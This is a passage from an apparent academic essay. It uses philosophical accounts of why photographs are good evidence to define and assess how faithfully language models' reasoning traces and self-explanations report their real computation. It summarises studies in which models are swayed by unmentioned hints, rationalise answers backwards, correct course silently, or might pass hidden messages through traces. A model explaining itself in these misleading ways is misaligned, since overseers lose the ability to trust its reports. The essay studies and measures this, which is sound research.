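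By 2018 Abell had also argued that good evidence can depend on beliefs. Gerhard Richter made his picture *Betty* by projecting a slide onto canvas, tracing the outlines and painting it in. The result depended on his judging which paints matched which parts of the image, but this process is generally an effective way to transmit information about how something looks. Abell contrasts it with an invented case in which Richter projects and paints an image of Cologne Cathedral, blurs it into grey, and then repaints it from memory. Painting from memory is generally much less effective, and she would judge the picture by that type of process even if Richter's own memory were extraordinary.

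But every process belongs to many types. Repainting from memory is one type, and repainting from memory by Richter is a narrower one. Abell says that the type viewers notice most affects how much they trust a picture but doesn't change how effective the process is. She also admits that it is unclear how effective a process must be to count as photographic. An insurer could reasonably use the narrowest type with a known track record, though this would not settle the philosophical question.

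### Can accuracy be guaranteed?

Robert Hopkins once claimed that photographs are necessarily accurate. As Abell reconstructs his argument, a photograph taken by accident shows things nobody meant it to show, so the photographer's intentions cannot determine what a photograph depicts. Hopkins therefore appealed to the intentions of the camera's designer, who meant viewers to see in each photograph whatever caused the marks on its surface. He concluded that if this intention sets the standard for what photographs depict, they must depict their causes accurately.

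Abell replies that we have to find out what designers intend, and that a designer could deliberately build a camera with a distorting lens. Designers also have no control over what happens in the darkroom. She accepts that photographs always represent their causes accurately in the way tree rings represent a tree's age, but a photograph can do that and still depict its cause wrongly. Even if photographs were necessarily accurate, that would not explain their richness. A badly focused photograph of a crime scene might contain no errors, but a detective would still want a sharp one.

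Hopkins's later view, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, is more careful. Hopkins calls a kind of mental state factive if states of that kind always represent things as they are. Knowledge is factive, because nobody can know that a bus is full when it is half empty. Hopkins claims that when traditional film photography works as it should, our experience of what a photograph shows is factive too, so if we see in the photograph that a river was frozen, it was frozen.

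Hopkins says how each part of the process should work without mentioning accuracy, because the claim would be trivial if "works as it should" just meant "produces an accurate picture". For example, the shutter should let in enough light to form a varied pattern on the film, but not so much that it washes the pattern out. The lens should make the rays from a point converge. Camera shake violates one of these norms, and so does airbrushing a disgraced politician out of a group photo.

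The norms also apply to viewers, who should see in a photograph what fits how it was made. This claim seems weaker. A viewer may mistake a lookalike in a photograph for a member of the royal family even when the camera and the viewer's eyes are working perfectly, and it is hard to state the norm the viewer broke without mentioning who was really there.

Hopkins thinks that handmade pictures cannot have a similar guarantee. The only norms that would ensure an accurate court drawing would require the artist to get the facts right, which makes the guarantee trivial. Ziska (2024), in *Factive Pictorial Experience and Indexical Drawing*, gives a good counterexample. A collaborator hid some coins under a sheet of paper, and Ziska rubbed the paper with a pencil without knowing what was there. The rubbing showed five euro coins, four of them tails up. The norms for making it concern the softness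 of the pencil, the thickness of the paper and keeping everything still, not accuracy. Ziska suggests that Hopkins might restrict his claim to pictures of objects at a distance.

Abell's example of the distorting lens does not refute Hopkins's later view, because that view applies only to systems designed to produce accurate pictures. But the view depends on how people happened to design photography, which brings Hopkins closer to Abell. Hopkins also admits that viewers often have to gamble that everything worked properly. The view covers only what happens when everything does, so the insurer cannot use it to judge how safe that gamble is.

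Digital cameras show the difference between a guarantee and a degree of reliability. Many measure only one colour at each point, and software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring sensors. The estimate can be wrong even when the camera works as designed, so by Hopkins's standard such photographs do not support factive experience of colour. On Abell's account, the process may still be very reliable about colour if only unusual scenes cause errors. A measure that comes in degrees is more useful here because almost no real source of evidence is perfect.

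### How photographs became reliable

Abell argues that photographs are reliable because most cameras, film or digital, perform the standard function of producing an accurate picture of most scenes. Cameras could have been made differently, Abell notes, and suggests that designers made them accurate because they expected customers to want accurate pictures. Walton had attributed the reliability of photographs to standard equipment and procedures, but equipment varies, and standardisation alone would not make pictures accurate. If every manufacturer had fitted the same distorting lens, all photographs would be wrong in the same way.

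Early photographs were also no richer than many paintings, but later cameras and colour film made them richer. Standardisation is still incomplete, because cameras can fail in very dim light and some photographers develop their own prints. A photographer might match a print by eye to a colour chart included in the scene, but this fails if the photographer is colour-blind.

It is also harder to mislead with a camera than with a pencil. Photographers who want to misrepresent a scene without overriding the camera have to use techniques that preserve some dependence on the scene, such as filters or lightening part of a print, and the number of these is limited. Digital editing has added more, and Abell accepts that tools for systematically changing shapes or colours make digital photography less reliable. But retouching pixel by pixel cuts the dependence on the scene, so in her view the result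 is no longer purely a photograph and does not count against photography's reliability. This keeps the definition intact but does little to help viewers, who, as Abell concedes, may be unable to tell such a picture from a photograph.

The philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes, realistic AI-generated videos of events that never happened, reduce the information that images carry. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) uses a comparison to animal signals to reply that deepfakes may make false positives more likely, but the threat to photographs and videos as evidence might still be negligible.

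Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, is more worried, and describes a radiologist, Derek, checking a batch of scans for lung cancer. A hacker has added fake tumours to every scan in the batch except the one Derek happens to open. He examines it carefully and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour. Matthews argues that Derek does not know this, because he could so easily have opened another scan and formed a false belief in the same way. Not everyone will agree, since some people ascribe knowledge in older thought experiments of this kind. But if Derek learnt about the hacker, he would have good reason to recheck the scan, even though nobody had altered it.

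## Faithfulness defined as counterfactual dependence

We can define faithfulness for a model's explanations by the kind of dependence that makes photographs good evidence, but we must first specify what should depend on what. Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning trace, A the answer, and M the internal process, meaning all the model's computation from the prompt to the answer.

### The shopper's list and the detective's list

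Answer-on-trace dependence holds when A would have been different if C had been different. If someone changes the 13 in the triangle trace to 16 and the model then answers 33 cm instead of 30 cm, the answer depends on that part of the trace. Explanation-on-process dependence holds when the explanation would have been different if M had been different. For example, if the model had recalled the answer from a textbook instead of working it out, a faithful explanation would not have described the same calculation.

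An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows the difference. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but the shopping depends on the man's list, whereas the detective's list depends on the shopping. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the man's mistake was in what he bought and the detective's was in what he wrote.

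A photograph of a street is like the detective's list, since it depends on the street but doesn't affect it. A trace that the model relies on is like the shopper's list. It helps produce the answer, so its influence on the answer doesn't show that it reports anything correctly.

A line in a reasoning trace can both report an earlier computation and affect a later one. The model writes "13" because an earlier computation produced that number, and later computation then uses it. But a line can also influence the answer without revealing why the model wrote it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Analysis of its internals indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Even if changing the 0.8 would have changed the answer,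 a reader of the derivation would wrongly think the model had found 0.8 before settling on 4.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, draw a similar distinction. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the trace, so only text written before the answer can be causally faithful. They give two reasons for measuring causal dependence separately. More capable models may solve more problems without a trace, and their explanations could still be accurate. Conversely, a model might come to use words differently from people, through gradual drift or because training rewarded hidden messages. Its answers would then depend on a trace from which a human reader could learn nothing useful.

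### What has to stay fixed

A photograph shows what was in front of the camera even if the photographer believed something else was there, whereas a painting can show what the painter assumes is there. A model's explanation can be like the painting, because the model can write it from what people usually say in support of an answer. Explanations therefore need something like the photograph's independence from belief.

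Suppose one version of a model adds 36 and 59 with a lookup table, and another adds digit by digit and carries the one. Both answer 95. If both also describe carrying the one, their explanations depend on the question and on how schools teach addition, but not on the process that produced the answer. To test whether an explanation depends on that process, we should therefore keep the question and answer the same and change only how the model computes the answer.

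Faithfulness is hard to separate from plausibility, and failing to separate them can make explanations look more faithful than they are. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models and found that larger models' explanations scored higher for faithfulness. But they point out that when a problem has one natural solution and a competent model uses it, the most plausible explanation will also be the faithful one. The model may therefore have learnt only to write what people find plausible. They suggest using tasks with several plausible routes to an answer to distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones.

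### Traces that vary with a hint and never mention it

An explanation can depend on M without mentioning what it depends on. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first part of the trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

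The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had evidently biased many small steps. Across all their traces, the word "Wait", which often marks a point where a model reconsiders an earlier step, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

These traces are like Abell's colour negative, which carries information about a red car without depicting it as red. A researcher with thousands of traces could count how often "Wait" appears and infer that some prompts contained hints, but someone reading a single trace could not. A useful definition of faithfulness must therefore also require content match, meaning that the explanation states what it carries information about.

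Not everyone accepts this condition. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can report everything in a large parallel computation. They split a hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer into two parts:

- direct effect = p(hint in prompt, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)
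- indirect effect = p(no hint, trace written under the hint) − p(no hint, original trace)

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the trace. With a professor's hint, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the traces did not mention the hint.

They also found that models sometimes mention a hint if they get enough attempts. For one model, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces was close to 90%. If the rate were the same for every question, a reader who sees only one trace, as most do, would have about a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

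Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may still have influenced the answer. But the indirect effect is a form of dependence of the answer on the trace, and a reader still can't tell from the trace whether a hint, such as a professor's opinion, changed the answer. "Incomplete" is a fair word for an explanation that leaves out a minor influence, but it seems too mild when the missing influence reversed the answer.

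With content match added to the definition, a model's explanations are faithful about a factor if they would cite it when it mattered and would not cite it when it didn't, with the question and answer otherwise the same. This is stricter than the ordinary sense of "faithful", which a single explanation can meet by luck.

### A worked example

Suppose a model screens job applications and explains every rejection. Age causes a rejection if the model would have accepted the same applicant at a different age. Let D be the chance that the explanation cites age when age causes the rejection, minus the chance that it cites age when age does not cause it.

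One model's explanations cite age with probability 0.95 when age causes the rejection and 0.05 when it doesn't, so D = 0.90. A second model's explanations cite age with probability 0.95 in both cases, so D = 0. Suppose each model rejects 1,000 people, 200 of them because of age.

| | Cites age, and age drove the rejection | Cites age, but age did not drive it | Share of these explanations that are right |
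|---|---|---|---|
| First model (D = 0.90) | 190 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 190 of 230, or 83% |
| Second model (D = 0) | 190 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 190 of 950, or 20% |

Age drove 20% of all the rejections, and it also drove 20% of those that the second model's explanations attribute to age. The explanation is true for 190 people, but even in their cases it is no evidence that age mattered, because each of them would probably have received the same explanation if age had played no part.

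D can also be negative. If explanations cited age with probability 0.05 when it mattered and 0.95 when it didn't, D would be −0.90. These explanations would vary with the process as strongly as the first model's do, and someone who knew this could reverse them to infer whether age mattered. They would fail only on content match, because they would usually be wrong about age.

A high D doesn't guarantee that most citations are correct. If age drove only 100 rejections in 10,000, the first model's explanations would cite it correctly 95 times and wrongly 495 times, so only 16% of the citations would be right. D also covers only one factor at a time, and because it averages over cases, it could be high overall but close to zero for, say, applicants over 60.

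In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues treat the explanation as a classifier that predicts whether a word inserted into the question changed the model's answer. The true-positive rate is the chance that the explanation cites the word when the word changed the answer, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it cites the word when the word didn't. D is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Siegel and colleagues don't use D, but their score, the correlation between citing the word and the word changing the answer, is zero exactly when D is zero.

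An older test counted only the true-positive rate, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, as Siegel and colleagues noted in 2024. Such an explanation cites everything in the question, whether or not it mattered, so D = 0. Asking for longer explanations has a similar but milder effect, since it tends to raise both the true-positive and false-positive rates.

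*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a similar idea to compare several concepts in one question. It estimates how much each concept affects the answer and how often the model's explanations imply that it does, and defines faithfulness as the agreement between the two. This is closer to Abell's richness, because explanations must be right about more than one concept to score well.

### Other definitions

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements, or desiderata:

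- Causal relevance: the individual steps matter, so replacing one with its negation should change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

They illustrate causal dependence by adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt. A model might copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the number came from. The earlier steps would remain but would not be the real reason for the answer.

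Causal relevance and causal dependence both concern the link from trace to answer, so an explanation written after the answer cannot meet either criterion, however accurate it is. This restriction is reasonable for traces, which Barez and colleagues study, but too narrow for self-explanations in general. Completeness is close to content match but covers only omissions, so an explanation that always cites age meets it for age even when age did not affect the answer.

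Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four requirements, including soundness, jointly necessary. The first statement seems right, since the explanation in the example of 97 was faithful even though its arithmetic was terrible.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning as information that flows from P through C to A, with no shortcut from P to A. This gives three conditions:

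- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, where H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the trace.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The three are logically independent. For example, a trace might make the answer obvious without affecting the model's answer, or it might affect the answer while leaving out something important that was in the prompt.

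This definition is good at finding shortcuts, but a trace can meet it without explaining the answer. Suppose the entire trace is "The perimeter is 30 cm", and the model copies its answer from there. The trace leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt adds no information, and changing the 30 to 40 changes the answer. All three conditions hold, but the trace doesn't show how the model arrived at 30.

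Defining the conditions doesn't settle how to measure them. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model's traces acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and the second's 54.3%. A measure of necessity based on blocking access to the trace wrongly ranked the second model above the first.

Barez and colleagues also define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model whose parts correspond to parts of the real system, so that matching changes to both have matching effects. For the model that judged 97 by its last digit, the simple model has one arrow, from "last digit" to "answer". An experimenter could check it by finding where the network represents the last digit, replacing the 7 there with an 8, and seeing whether the answer changes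 to "no".

Causal abstraction gives the best account of what makes an explanation true of a process. But it doesn't require that the explanation would have changed if the process had, so a stock explanation passes if it happens to describe the network correctly. This matters a great deal to someone who has only the text, but not to researchers who can check the network directly, because they don't need the explanation as evidence.

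| Definition | Must the answer depend on the text? | Must the text state what mattered? | Must the text change when the process does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four desiderata | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Information flow | Yes | No | Only as far as the answer-relevant content of the prompt changes |
| Causal abstraction | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual dependence with content match | No | Yes | Yes |

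Under all of these definitions, an explanation can be coherent and convincing without being faithful. None of them refers to the reader's opinions. By contrast, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* that a good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes. That may well be true of good explanations, but an explanation's faithfulness doesn't depend on who reads it.

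### What "had the process been different" means

We can easily imagine a different scene in front of a camera, but "had the process been different" is ambiguous for a neural network. It could refer to a change in the input, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), the weights (the numbers it learnt in training), or the random sampling of tokens.

Changing the input is easiest, since it requires only access to the model. But the model reads the input again when it writes its explanation, so the input may affect the decision process and the explanation separately. For example, if we delete the age from an application, the explanation will probably stop citing age because there is no longer an age to cite, whatever drove the decision. Siegel and colleagues' comparison is better in this respect, because the inserted word is always in the question and only its effect on the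 answer varies.

Changing the activations intervenes on M itself and leaves the text alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that an explanation written after the answer comes from a further computation, which might never use whatever drove the answer. The experiments tested whether it does, using a false expert opinion that strongly influenced the answers. In the most promising case, editing a direction in the activations that tracked which option the expert had named affected the explanation step more than a random edit did. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on having the right labels. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the link is "not established", which leaves open whether it exists.

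Editing a model's weights produces a slightly different model. In one test, Zaman and Srivastava train a model to unlearn a single step of its trace, then ask the question again without any trace. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to check whether tests of faithfulness can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, an edit meant to change one can also change the other. For example, a model trained to reject older applicants on examples full of remarks about age may start to mention age because the examples did. The most informative edit would change how the model decides and as little else as possible.

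When a model samples tokens at random, it is less clear what we mean by what it "would have" written in reply to another prompt. A model's temperature controls how much randomness goes into its choice of tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same output, at least approximately. We can then learn what the model would have written in reply to another prompt by running it on that prompt. Siegel and colleagues used temperature zero to avoid changes due only to chance.

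Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that running the model on the new prompt is still the right method, though the result is now a range of outputs with probabilities. Because each token's probabilities depend on all the text before it, every token must be drawn again for a new prompt, and the original draws carry no information about the new ones. Beckers calls this the simple semantics and proves that it follows if we treat the sampling as truly random.

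An alternative is to keep the original run's random numbers and change only the prompt. Beckers thinks this takes the computer too literally. Programs generate their random numbers from a seed, which might be the time of day. The most likely answer to "What if the prompt had been different?" could therefore change if we added "and it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday".

Other researchers use a sampling method that stores the random numbers and favours counterfactual outputs close to the actual one. Beckers shows how strong this preference can be with a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely whatever the prompt. If the model picks 1, this method implies that it would certainly have picked 1 under a different prompt too, whereas under the simple semantics all 1,000 numbers remain equally likely. The preference is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models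 with fewer runs, but Beckers points out that it makes it harder to find small prompt changes that greatly change the output.

The choice affects what we can say about a single answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with a hint and 30% without it, and we observe one case where it received the hint and gave the hinted answer. Under the simple semantics, the chance that it would have answered differently without the hint is 70%. If we hold the random numbers fixed, the chance can be anything from 62.5% to 87.5%, depending on how the program turns random numbers into tokens, even though all such programs behave identically in ordinary use. This ambiguity is unavoidable when an investigator asks whether a hint caused one particular answer, but it has little effect on D, which compares rates over many cases.

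Beckers covers only changes to the prompt and leaves changes to a model's parameters for future work. The same reasoning seems to extend to edited traces. If so, the text before the edit stays the same and the model generates everything after it again. Macar and colleagues do this when they test individual sentences. They also found that sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere usually changed the model's decisions much less than sentences the model itself might have written at that point. An edit can therefore make a trace look less influential than it is if the new sentence doesn't fit.

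## Does the answer depend on the reasoning trace?

The answer's dependence on the reasoning trace is the easiest kind of dependence to test, because a trace is text. An experimenter can change a line, give the model the question with the altered trace, and see whether the answer changes. The results vary so much with the task, the model and how the trace is edited that there is no general answer to whether models use their traces.

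### Four ways to edit a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four tests, each meant to rule out a way a trace could be unfaithful. The experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only about four sentences.

- Early answering: they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is already fixed after one sentence, the model may have written the rest to justify a conclusion it had reached.
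- Adding mistakes: another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. This tests for the same problem in a different way.
- Filler: they replaced the trace with rows of dots. If dots helped as much as words, the benefit would come from the extra computation that a longer text allows, and the words would not reveal what that computation was.
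- Paraphrasing: a model that could not see the question reworded the trace. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the original phrasing carried information in a code that readers can't see.

The dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. So for this model, neither extra computation nor a hidden code seems to explain why traces help. The results of early answering and adding mistakes varied widely across tasks. The table gives a score for each task, which is 0 if the edits never change the answer and rises the more often they do.

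| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Answers depended on the trace more in LogiQA than in any other task except algebra, even though the trace hardly improved accuracy on LogiQA.

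Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by measuring how often the answer changed when there was no trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On a separate set of addition problems, larger models relied on the trace less, and all models relied on it less when the sums were easier. This is probably because a model doesn't need its trace for problems it can solve without one.

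A reasoning trace could score low on these tests and still be faithful. As Lanham and colleagues point out, a model could settle on an answer first and then accurately describe how it got there. Such a trace would be like the detective's list, which is correct although it had no effect on the shopping.

### How much each step matters

Checking only whether the answer changes misses smaller effects. If an edit lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 60%, the model will usually still give that answer. Newer tests therefore measure the probabilities.

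Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step with an irrelevant fact, have the model write the rest of the trace again, and see how much less probable the original answer has become:

score = log p(answer | question, original trace) − log p(answer | question, altered trace)

A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference. At 0.69 the original answer is half as probable as before, and at 3 it is about one-twentieth as probable. The replacement comes from a collection of about 350,000 facts and sums. A program finds the group of facts closest in topic to the original step and picks the fact in that group least like the step. The model then rewrites that fact in the style of the trace.

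On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, three small models had average scores between 0.58 and 1.16. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, their scores were only 0.03 to 0.09. One StrategyQA question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. Replacing any of the four steps in one model's trace made no measurable difference to its answer.

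LIFT is mainly meant to train models to rely more on their traces, and it raised the StrategyQA scores to between 0.45 and 0.72. The comparison models had been trained on final answers alone, which may have made them rely less on their traces. But a higher score on this measure is not always better. A model that notices an irrelevant line and recovers from it gets a low score, although we would often want it to do that. When Swaroop and colleagues left correct answers out of the training, one model's arithmetic score rose from 1.33 to 3.14 while its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%.

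Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied where in a trace the influence lies. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and look at the model's margin, which is how far its internal score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

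NLDD = 100 × (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with clean trace|

NLDD is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. A negative value means that the damage made the model more confident of the correct answer.

In tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, corrupting a step in arithmetic problems removed 97% of the margin for Llama, 96% for DeepSeek and 61% for Gemma. On logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every wumpus is a zumpus"), it removed 84% for DeepSeek and 21% for Llama, but Gemma's margin grew by about half. Gemma already got 99% of these puzzles right, so the corruption had little room to raise its accuracy and raised its confidence instead.

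Ye and colleagues call Gemma's behaviour "anti-faithful" and conclude that its trace was a rationalisation written after the fact. That conclusion seems too strong, because damaging a trace that had no effect on the answer would not have changed the margin. Damaging Gemma's trace made its answer more certain, so the answer did depend on the trace. Gemma probably had another way to solve the puzzles, and the trace interfered with it.

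They also define a "reasoning horizon", the step after the first at which corruption does the most damage on average. They place it 70 to 85% of the way through a trace and say that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their detailed results vary more widely. The horizon was step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek on arithmetic, and the last of 16 steps for both DeepSeek and Llama on the logic puzzles, which left no later steps to assess.

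The way Ye and colleagues edit traces also makes the horizon hard to interpret. They delete everything after the corrupted step, so a late corruption leaves most of the trace intact. As they acknowledge, a small effect could mean that the model doesn't rely on the step, or that the earlier steps were already enough to produce the answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that many steps have almost no effect. They slightly change the numbers in a step and ask for the final answer straight away. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, to see whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

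TTS = ½ (|change in p(answer), earlier steps intact| + |change in p(answer), earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. A test that used only the intact trace would measure a drop of 0.02, and the step would seem unimportant. The score also doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so Gemma would count as using its trace by this measure.

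Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, so the two effects add up to at most one percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were passages where the model appears to stop and check its work, the "aha moments" of the title. A model may write a correct check and still give a wrong answer based on the altered steps before it.

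Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, which supports the claim that the model didn't need them. Zhao and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separates steps the model uses from steps it ignores. When they added this direction to correct checks that a model had ignored, it switched to the right answer in up to 51% of cases. The words of the trace were the same before and after, so a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the model used them.

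"Decorative" is still too strong a word for some of these steps. The test makes the model answer immediately, so it misses steps that help by shaping what the model writes next. A line like "let's try coordinates instead" might not help the model answer by itself, yet determine the rest of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal pathway.

Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. This result and the seemingly opposite one from Lanham and colleagues can both be right. Lanham and colleagues removed whole traces, often on questions that a large model could answer without one, whereas Zhao and colleagues altered single steps in long traces for harder problems.

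### Inserting an argument for the wrong answer

An edit can change a model's answer and still leave a muddle, with reasoning that supports one option and an answer that names another. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore test for consistency as well as influence. They insert a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. OpenAI's o3 model wrote these arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. A model passes on a problem if it meets two conditions:

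- Stance consistency (χ): the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the text explains why it changes course. This must be true of both the ordinary output, o, and the output after the insertion, o′.
- Causal influence (κ): the inserted argument changes either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer.

A problem scores 1 if χ(o) = χ(o′) = κ(o, o′) = 1, and 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues count only problems where the inserted argument opposes the model's original conclusion, since no change would be expected otherwise.

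Twelve openly available models failed the test about half the time. Qwen3-32B passed on 73% of problems and gpt-oss-120b on 27.5%. Pass rates averaged 70% in law, 28% in mathematics and 24% in code. Most failures were inconsistencies after the inserted false argument. These were often silent corrections, in which the model accepts the argument in its reasoning and then gives a different answer without explanation. This is a problem for anyone relying on the trace, because it leads to a different conclusion from the model's answer.

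Model size had no consistent effect on the pass rate, but reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers and formatting, lowered it. Among models that had already learnt from worked examples, the rate fell from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another after reinforcement learning was added. Once Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and tasks, accuracy had almost no relationship with the pass rate.

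Under the definition of causal influence, a model can fail the test even when its text describes exactly what happened. Suppose the model says the inserted argument is wrong, identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer. It fails because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

### Measuring where the information comes from

Jia and colleagues leave the trace as it is and block the model's access to it. This gives a measure of what they call necessity, with P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

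KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. KL-Nec is therefore large if the model's answer probabilities change a lot when it can no longer read its trace. Sufficiency is measured with a separate model that reads only the trace.

The KL-Nec measure ranked two models in the opposite order to how often their traces acknowledged a hint. Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure, and it may be one. But acknowledging a hint is different from relying on the trace, so the model that acknowledged hints more often may have relied on its trace less.

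They prefer a measure based on gradients. A gradient, in this case, is how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token. Their score is the trace's share of the total:

Grad-Nec = (sum of gradient sizes over the trace) / (sum over prompt, trace and answer)

This avoids strange inputs because the text doesn't change. However, the effect of slightly changing the numbers that represent "13" may be a poor guide to what would happen if the trace contained "16" instead.

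Jia and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer. They changed the suggested number either in the prompt or where the trace repeated it, and compared the effects. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the copy in the prompt mattered increasingly. Under several modified training methods, the two copies continued to matter about equally, or the copy in the trace mattered more. One of these methods let only the trace's tokens contribute directly to weight updates.

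None of these measures considers whether the model relies on the steps that the trace presents as support for the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, address this. A language model first works out which earlier steps each later step logically needs. In the triangle trace, for instance, the answer needs the line that adds 5, 12 and 13, but not the remark that one side is missing. With Y for the answer and q for the question, they then divide what the answer draws from the trace into two parts:

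- D₁ = I(Y; all other steps | q, supporting steps)
- D₂ = I(Y; supporting steps | q)

I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, given the variables after the bar. The answer's unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), the share of its dependence on the trace that the stated logic doesn't account for. The same calculation works for each step, and adding up the parts gives a score for the whole trace.

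To check the measure, Liu and colleagues gave a model its own earlier answer, said an expert thought it was correct, and told the model not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, from 2.9% to 6.2% on harder mathematics, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. The score for the whole trace did not rise. When they secretly supplied an outline of the reasoning instead, the whole-trace score rose from 26% to 33% on the factual questions, but only by about one percentage point in mathematics. These changes are in the expected direction but mostly small. Like Han and colleagues, they found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and whether the answers were correct.

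The measure is a share, so it doesn't show how much the model uses the trace overall. An answer with D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 99 has the same 1% unfaithfulness as one with D₁ = 0.001 and D₂ = 0.099, although the second hardly depends on the trace. Researchers should report the total alongside the share. The measure also relies on a language model to identify the supporting steps correctly.

### Edits that the model would never write

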